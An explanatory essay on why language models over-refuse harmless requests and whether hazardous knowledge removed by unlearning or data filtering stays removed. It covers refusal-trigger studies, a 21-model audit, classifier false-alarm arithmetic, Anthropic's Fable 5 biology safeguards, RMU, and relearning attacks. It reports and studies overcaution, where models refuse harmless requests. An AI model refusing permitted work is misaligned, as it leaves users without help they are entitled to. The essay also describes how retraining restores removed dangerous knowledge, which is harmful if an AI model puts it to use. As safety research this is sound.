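A model can learn to refuse harmless requests because the harmful requests in its training contain a lot of harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but refusal training teaches the model to associate refusal with the whole request, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

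### The filing cabinet test

To see whether refusal triggers cause over-refusal, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and leave the rest. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The last version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

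The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused these harmless requests. Its original safety training had already been removed, so nearly all the refusals came from the new training.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained only to refuse | Ordinary requests mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
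| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals can succeed by refusing everything, so the third column is to be expected. The last column is better evidence, because each ordinary request there had four times the weight of a harmful one, yet refusals still became more common the closer a request was to the harmful original. But the model also refused 45% of the most distant versions, so some of its tendency to refuse didn't depend on similarity. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss evasive answers.

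They then tried to correct the problem with better harmless examples. They trained one model on harmful requests plus about 22,000 ordinary ones from a public collection called Alpaca, and another on the same harmful requests plus only 248 harmless ones built from the refusal triggers.

| Test | Before training | 22,000 ordinary requests | 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
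| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched requests worked far better, even with about one-ninetieth as many examples. However, the model still refused most of the harmless lookalikes, and it answered more harmful requests.

If safeguards are the repertoire and harmless requests are self, then over-refusal is autoimmunity. This case resembles a detector that survived because the program tested it on too little self. The Alpaca collection is large, but few of its requests resemble harmful ones, so it seldom tests refusals where they are most likely to go wrong. A larger sample would help little if it also lacked such requests.

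### When the labels are correct

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked how refusal spread during training. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. This is much milder than the near-total refusal in Xue and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the training recipe.

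Lu and colleagues tracked how likely the smallest model was to refuse three prompts: how to "terminate" people the user didn't like, how to eliminate jobs at the user's company, and what happens when a hurricane forms. Even for ordinary prompts like the hurricane question, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

They explain this with a measure of how similar two prompts are to the model. If training teaches it to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, the effect on another prompt *x′* is roughly:

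change in the probability of refusing *x′* ∝ similarity of *x′* to *x*

Similarity here means how much a weight change that affects the response to one prompt also affects the response to the other, not how alike their wording is. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and ordinary refusal training did not reduce it.

An obvious remedy is to include the lookalikes in training, labelled with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why models can still refuse them after that. For each training example, a program calculates a gradient, which determines how to adjust every weight so that the desired response becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of gradient:

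- *h*, the average gradient from harmful requests, which teaches the model to refuse them
- *a*, the gradient that would teach it to answer a harmless lookalike
- *r*, the gradient that would teach it to refuse that lookalike

One small training step on the harmful requests changes the model's preference for refusing the lookalike by about:

step size × (r · h − a · h)

The dot products measure how much two gradients point the same way. If *r · h* is 0.6 and *a · h* is 0.2, the step makes both responses to the lookalike more likely, but it strengthens the refusal three times as much. Chen and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful requests' gradients also pointed in similar directions and so added up, while the lookalikes' gradients were more scattered.

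The combined influence of the harmful examples can therefore outweigh that of the lookalikes, even when the lookalikes are labeled correctly. The formula covers a single small step, and the main measurements come from a model released in 2023, so the effect could be weaker in current models.

The comparison with an undertested detector also fails here. In the 1994 algorithm, one match with self removes a detector permanently, just as a dead T cell cannot return. Training on a correctly labelled harmless request changes a model's weights only slightly, and training on the next batch of harmful requests can reverse that change.

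Giving harmful examples less weight would reduce the push, but it could also weaken the refusals developers want. Chen and colleagues instead leave the gradients from harmful examples unchanged and remove the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along the shared refusal directions. They also train the model to represent harmful examples and lookalikes differently. Their method beat the next-best method by up to 14% on over-refusal and up to 1.2% on safety.

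### An audit of 21 models

Developers often treat over-refusal as the price of safety. If that price were fixed, the models that refused the most harmless requests would be the ones that gave the fewest harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this pattern in 21 open-weight models. They calculated two error rates for each:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts tested

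harmful compliance rate = harmful prompts answered unsafely ÷ harmful prompts tested

The main results come from OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look like harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, but three models in their full results have lower rates, down to 0.04%.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
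| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B fit a trade-off, since each did well on one measure and badly on the other. Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata don't fit that pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B is about the same size as Llama-3-8B and did at least as well on harmful prompts, while refusing about a fourteenth as many harmless ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones.

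Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, or practically zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful prompts.

That conclusion is too strong because it depends on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in their published results is about −0.38, meaning that models that refuse more tend, moderately, to comply less. With so few models, this could be chance, but there could also be a real trade-off that some developers handle much better than others.

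Harmful compliance is also hard to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models as judges, whose results had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% on a test of hateful content, and the other gave it 1.12%. Most disagreements concerned partial help or answers that opened with a warning.

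Over-refusal rates depend on the test too. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 1.56% on XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of prompts on a third benchmark, BOLD, which is mostly innocuous text based on Wikipedia. None of these figures measures the share of everyday requests a model would refuse.

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts on the same test. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. The highest rate of harmful compliance for any group was 8.99%, by Airavata on prompts about people with mental disabilities. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training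 contains many examples about the most prominent groups and too few about others, which would explain both kinds of error.

All the models date from 2023 to early 2025, and most have about seven to nine billion parameters. The audit used only English and left out closed models such as Claude and GPT. It also did not include attackers who reworded a prompt after each refusal, so Qwen-2.5-7B's low rate of harmful compliance is not evidence that it can withstand a determined attack.

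### Moving the threshold or separating the groups

A developer also cannot predict from a comparison between models what will happen when one model becomes stricter. A safety classifier usually gives each request a score and blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks at least as many harmful requests and at least as many harmless ones, so that classifier does have a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones.

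Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. To catch 90% of harmful requests, the developer has to block 24% of harmless ones. Catching 95% means blocking 36%. If better training moves the averages four standard deviations apart, the developer can catch 95% of harmful requests and block only 0.9% of harmless ones.

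Qwen-2.5-7B may separate the two groups better than Llama-3-8B does. The fixes from Xue, Lu and Chen are all meant to improve this separation, as is OpenAI's safe-completion training, which evaluates the answer instead of the request.

### A false alarm rate of 1%

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks will be harmless, even if it separates the two groups well. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a false alarm rate of 1%. It blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. If it also catches all 100 harmful requests, it blocks 10,099 in total, and about one in 101 of those is harmful.

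More realistically, the classifier would miss some. The table assumes that it catches 90 of the 100 and shows the effect of reducing false alarms.

| False alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 90 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

T cells have a similar problem because almost everything they meet is self. The body reduces this problem partly through co-stimulation, a second signal that a T cell needs before it attacks. A developer can likewise send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check, although this helps less if both checks make the same mistakes.

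Whether a 1% rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the first row, the service blocks 111 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That is too many if the harmful requests are for rude jokes, but acceptable if a single one getting through could help someone start an epidemic.

If each harmless request had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, a nurse or a biology student would be blocked far more often than someone planning a holiday, because medical and biological questions look more like the ones the classifier is meant to catch.

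### Claude Fable 5 and the mitochondria question

Anthropic accepted a very high false alarm rate when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, intentionally blocking almost all biology questions. AIChief's *Claude Fable Dodges the Powerhouse of the Cell* summarises tests by The Verge, in which Fable 5 would not define mitochondria, describe cell membranes, or explain what causes hay fever or how mRNA vaccines work. But it answered "what is DNA" and "what is cancer", and discussed chlorine gas as a chemical weapon.

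Fable 5 could have answered the questions, but separate classifiers intercepted them. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, which usually answered correctly. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It does less damage than a refusal because a student still learns what mitochondria do, but a researcher with a hard problem loses the abilities that made Fable 5 worth using.

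Anthropic explained the decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial research can also look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

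Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A broad block let people use Fable 5 for everything else in the meantime. The company judged that one missed request could be catastrophic and that many false alarms were tolerable. That argument is reasonable for requests that could help develop a weapon, but much weaker for a question about hay fever, except as a temporary measure while the classifier could not tell the two apart.

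pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The irony was that Anthropic had promoted the model partly as a tool for drug discovery.

Critics objected even more strongly to a different safeguard, which made Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced AI models. The biology safeguard at least displayed a notice, but this one took effect without telling the user. Critics argued that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic soon apologised and made this safeguard visible too.

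*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which is relevant to false alarms in general. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Making safeguards visible may therefore worsen over-blocking at first, but users can't report a safeguard's mistakes if they don't know it has fired.

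### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from permitted content, and described benign uses in detail as exceptions. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

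The update mainly helped with everyday health questions, biology education and clinical work. For example, a patient asking for help with a lab report became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went from Fable 5 to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It also deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

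Like the remedy from Xue and colleagues, this adds harmless examples close to the boundary. It is also the clearest case of a developer treating over-refusal as a fault in the safeguard and correcting it there, instead of changing the main model.

The 85% figure is hard to interpret, however, because Anthropic did not give the starting rate. If the first classifier blocked 90% of harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 13.5% blocked. If it blocked 20%, the cut would leave 3%. Anthropic's descriptions of the figure also differ. The August announcement applies it to all biology fallbacks, whereas *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

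Anthropic said it had verified that the new version of the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research but, in a more serious omission, did not publish the share of harmful requests that either version misses. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and how much came from a looser threshold.

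The total number of blocks would not show whether a new classifier misses more harmful requests. In the base-rate example, an 85% cut in false alarms reduces total blocks from 10,089 to 1,590. If the new classifier also caught only 60 harmful requests instead of 90, the total would be nearly the same, at 1,560. Users complain about false alarms, but people whose harmful requests get through have no reason to report it. Publishing the miss rate could help attackers choose a target, so there may be good security reasons to withhold it, but an independent evaluator could check it in private.

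### Access for verified researchers

For professional biology, Anthropic has since relied on information outside the request. In September 2026 it introduced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but still sends life-science research to Opus models. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed for professional research, and scientists can use it only through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. At launch the programme had enrolled its first participants, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

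Verifying who is asking lets a system treat a toxicologist and a poisoner differently even when they send the same words, which more training examples cannot do. Researchers who lack verified access may lose considerable help. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to chosen targets did so in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

Knowing that someone is a scientist does not show what their research is for. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. A verification programme therefore still needs to monitor what its members do. It can also exclude legitimate researchers, such as those at small or foreign institutions, who still face the same blocks.

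Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life-science researchers to apply for advanced capabilities through the same programme. OpenAI has described a similar scheme for selected institutions and concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Users still complain about Claude, but the latest complaints concern AI research. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that users in November accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. A more precise classifier would not restore those skills, because the limits are in the model itself.

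## Whether removed knowledge stays removed, and what is lost with it

Users can't switch off a limit inside the model, like the one on Fable 5.2's AI research skills, which gives it an advantage over a classifier. But further training can change the weights again, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do that training. How long knowledge stays removed seems to depend heavily on when developers remove it. Data filtering acts before pretraining, and unlearning acts after it. A newer approach trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining.

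### How RMU redirects a model

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) among the most widely used unlearning methods. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that borders on weapons work, so a low score suggests that a model could not help much with the weapons work itself.

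Each layer of a language model turns every token it reads into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the next layer works from those numbers. RMU retrains a few of the lower layers so that dangerous text always produces the same meaningless representation and harmless text produces the same one as before. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the quantity that training reduces, which in simplified notation is:

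loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over dangerous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over harmless text

Here *h* is a token's current representation, and *h₀* is its representation in the original model. The vector *u* is a random direction of length one, *c* sets how far along *u* the target lies, and *α* is the weight given to preserving harmless knowledge.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If "anthrax" starts at (4, 2), it adds (4 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 40 to the loss, and training moves it towards (6, 8). "Smallpox" starts at (5, 1) and moves to the same place. The later layers then receive the same numbers for both words, so their output can't depend on which one the question was about. "Yeast" stays where it is, because moving it would increase the second half of the loss.

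After this treatment, the model answers instead of refusing. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), it answers with low confidence and often writes nonsense because the scrambled representations make its scores for the next word close to random.

The first results looked very good. In an early version of their paper, Li, Pan and colleagues used a forerunner of RMU that pushed representations towards those of a novice instead of towards a random point. A seven-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also ran an automated attack on a larger model, using one prompt from each of two subjects. The attack got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned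 version even after 2,500 steps.

The unlearned model's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but the loss was larger in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. The model retained its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security.

According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, RMU is also highly sensitive to keywords, and once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts everything that follows in the prompt. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that harmless questions get worse answers when they contain words from the removed material. A patient who asks about a lab report that names a pathogen could therefore get nonsense about the rest of the report too.

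### Why more training brings the knowledge back

RMU changes only a few layers, so much of what the model knew about a subject is probably still in the other weights. To restore that knowledge, further training only has to undo the misdirection, which is much easier than teaching the subject from the beginning.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more exact explanation. A model's representations vary a lot along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. They found that unlearning mostly moves representations along the few dominant directions. Retraining pushes back along the same ones, and in a simplified model of the process:

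share of the change that retraining reverses ≈ 1 − e^(−aσ²n)

Here σ² is the variance of the representations along a direction, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *a* is a constant. When retraining has reversed 99% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In their measurements, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions.

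They also tested whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of cybersecurity facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They split the facts so that each group gave as little information as possible about the other. If unlearning had erased the facts, retraining on one group should have done little to restore the other.

| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Held-out facts after unlearning | Held-out facts after retraining on the others |
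|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | not tested |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, aimed at minor directions | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| Best combination of methods | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

When retrained after RMU, the model regained about 90% of what it had lost on facts that were not in the retraining data. RMU had also lowered its general knowledge score by twelve points, far more than it did for the 2024 model, so the side effects vary a lot with the model and settings.

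As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose aiming unlearning at the minor directions. This alone hardly helped RMU, but combined with a different unlearning method and an earlier technique for protecting other knowledge, it left the model close to guessing even after retraining. So unlearning may not have to be shallow, but this is one result against one kind of retraining.

Most other evaluations also suggest that current methods hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that a model can appear to have forgotten a subject while its representations remain recoverable, and concludes that no single measure can certify that knowledge is gone. The 2026 survey cites a finding that unlearning is no more robust in this respect than ordinary safety training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews work in which unlearned models leaked removed information without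 any retraining, which suggests that the two prompts in the 2024 test were too few. As mentioned earlier, Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods hide hazardous knowledge.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes models relearn removed knowledge more slowly than several older methods do, though it still falls short of retraining a model without the unwanted data. Progress is hard to judge because most evaluations test only whether the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), they don't directly test whether the change spread beyond the target subject to related knowledge.

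### Deep Ignorance

If a model never learns a subject, retraining cannot uncover hidden knowledge of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in how much text about dangerous biology the researchers had first removed from the training data.

Their filter has two stages:

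1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the total.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the dangerous subject.

The first stage, a blocklist, takes little computation because it only looks up words, and the whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The second stage, a classifier, restores harmless documents that the blocklist caught, such as a news report about a hospital. The data for the most strongly filtered model did not go through this second stage, so it excluded every document the blocklist caught, between 8 and 10% of the total. The data for a second model was filtered by the same blocklist alone for most of training, and the classifier restored harmless documents only in the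 final phase.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. At that setting, removing 98 hazardous documents would also discard about 125 harmless ones.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On dangerous biology, they scored somewhat above chance on multiple-choice questions, but no better than chance when they could not see a list of possible answers. They also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

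O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated ability, but their tests left out the subjects where loss was most likely. They tested the models' remaining knowledge of biology with high-school and college questions, and excluded virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the removed material. The 2024 unlearning method did some of its worst damage in virology.

Three hundred million tokens is also a small amount, about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that even the relatively harmless WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

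Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. Retraining on viral proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model, with three billion parameters.

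### Does ignorance guarantee slow learning?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from missing knowledge. They prove that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it almost at once. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer to every question *x* is *x* itself, and a model answers *a* × *x*. If *a* is 0, the model answers 0 to everything and contains no information about the subject. One training step can change *a* to 1, which makes every answer correct.

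They also retrained the published *Deep Ignorance* models. Under ordinary conditions, the filtered model lagged well behind the unfiltered one after 293 steps. Under conditions that favoured the filtered model, it caught up on the questions used for retraining, scoring 69.3% against the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On new questions, it improved from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%.

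In these runs, more than half of the filter's apparent advantage on new questions disappeared, but some of it may have remained. The experiment used only three runs of each kind and a small amount of retraining. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly and still consider filtering useful. But their result means that a model's current lack of knowledge doesn't show how long that lack will last. Developers have to measure this with the strongest retraining they can devise.

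### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents wastes useful text. An article about growing vegetables indoors might mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. In the more effective of their two versions, they replace each unwanted token with a placeholder, and the model never learns to predict what was there.

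Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to filter it out of the training data while keeping biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

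In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering could reduce medical ability as much as document filtering did while preserving more ability in biology. The largest model trained with token filtering lost a little ability in biology but nothing measurable in other subjects. Retraining it took 13 times as much medical text as retraining a model treated with RMU.

The filtered models still answered medical questions, but badly, and one response described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer would still want such a model to decline. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. This is surprising, because it seems reasonable to expect that a model needs to know something about a subject to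 recognise it. The model with document filtering did poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Their explanation is that the model with token filtering only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This makes its refusals fairly imprecise. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse the other.

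### Suppression during pretraining

Even after good filtering, a model can piece together some medicine from biology papers, news and fiction. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore adds active suppression to document filtering. It too uses medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the subject closest to it.

They first remove the documents with the most medical content, which make up 20% of the training text. Ordinary training on the rest adjusts the weights to make the correct next word more likely. After every 50 steps of this, the program takes one suppression step on a selection of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make their correct next words less likely. Ordinary training then resumes and may repair much of the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects before the next suppression step.

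To measure how long the effect lasts, Glarou and Jaggi retrained each model on medical papers until it could predict new ones as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. Task loss is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to test questions. The task loss figures show the increase over the unfiltered model's loss before any retraining.

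| Method | Medical task loss | Biology task loss | Retraining needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

Before retraining, RMU appeared to remove the most medical knowledge. But recovering that knowledge took only 1.5 times as much retraining as with filtering alone, while with suppression it took about 20 times as much. Testing what a model knows at release can therefore give the wrong ranking of how well these methods resist retraining.

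RMU also did the most damage to biology. Suppression did about half as much, though still more than filtering alone. But in the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression did slightly more damage than RMU, increasing biology loss by 1.01 compared with 0.96.

Training programs keep a running record of recent adjustments and use it to decide the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the model seemed to forget far more medicine than when each had its own, but nearly all of the extra forgetting disappeared in the first few steps of retraining. Sharing a record also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi therefore keep separate records.

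They found that the advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as much retraining in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest, though they changed some settings for the largest. They pretrained only one model for each condition, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Every model eventually recovered. The suppressed model needed about as much text as twenty novels, or 0.01% of its pretraining text, though it remained worse than the filtered model at medical questions for some time after it could predict medical papers.

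O'Brien and colleagues also tried to counter dangerous biology knowledge by training models on false information. They had a language model rewrite texts on the subject so that the facts were wrong, then added these to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

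Shilov and colleagues remove an unwanted subject instead of suppressing it. During pretraining, they let text on that subject adjust only a small, reserved part of the weights, and afterwards they set that part to zero. This helps when a filter misses some documents, because the model tends to store what it learns from those in the reserved part too. Recovering the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

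These token counts are comparable only within one study. Filtering lasted for 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but only 0.10 million in *DETER*, and the two studies used different models, subjects and filters. They also tested for the return of knowledge differently, one through answers to questions and the other through predictions of medical papers. RMU did better than filtering in *DETER* only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. Still, in both studies, the effects of acting before or during pretraining lasted longer than those of relying on RMU afterwards.

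### What cannot be separated from its neighbours

Where researchers looked closely enough to tell, each of these methods also made the model worse at the subject most closely related to the one removed. The protein experiment is a partial exception, because filtering out viral proteins hardly affected how well the model handled other proteins. Many other proteins apparently have little to do with viral ones, so a model can learn one group without the other.

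Medicine and biology overlap much more, and attack and defence in cybersecurity overlap more still. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the latter pair as a case where it is still unclear whether filtering can limit one and spare the other. Li, Pan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could give the public an unlearned model and give approved security professionals and virologists the original. Anthropic's verification programme follows much the same principle, but varies the safeguards instead of the knowledge.

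The immune system tolerates these losses better than a model does. When the thymus deletes a T cell that could also have recognised a virus, other T cells with different receptors can often respond to the same virus, but a model that has lost its knowledge of virology has no second copy of it.

### Why the thymus never finishes

The thymus kills most of the strongly self-reactive T cells before they can reach the tissues they would attack, much as a data filter removes material before a model trains on it. Current unlearning looks more like anergy, in which T cells survive but stop responding, because retraining can revive the hidden knowledge much as a strong stimulus can revive those T cells.

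Killing a T cell does not stop the body from making another with the same receptor, because the body generates receptors at random. Yates's figures imply that about three self-reactive cells die for every T cell that matures. At that ratio, a young mouse, which releases one to three million new T cells a day, must delete about three to nine million self-reactive ones every day.

A model whose weights never change produces no new knowledge in this way, so one early removal could last as long as the model does. But few models stay isolated. People retrain them, connect them to search engines and give them documents, and each of these can bring back what the filter removed. Nearly all new T cells pass through the thymus, but a pretraining filter covers only one of the several routes by which information can reach a model.

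Filtering documents is also harder than screening T cells, because the thymus tests a receptor that the T cell carries, while a document doesn't contain the ability a model might gain from it. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's grasp of a subject without mentioning it. A sufficiently capable model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this as an open question, and experiments on models with a few billion parameters cannot settle it for much larger ones.

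### Models that search and models that keep learning

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when given only the questions but well when the prompt included the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also warns that a model can regain a missing capability through online search.

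Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did help here. Developers apply it after pretraining to scramble a model's internal activity on chosen topics, and it prevented the model from using the abstract even when the abstract was in the prompt. This supports layering defences, but layering has limits, since no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

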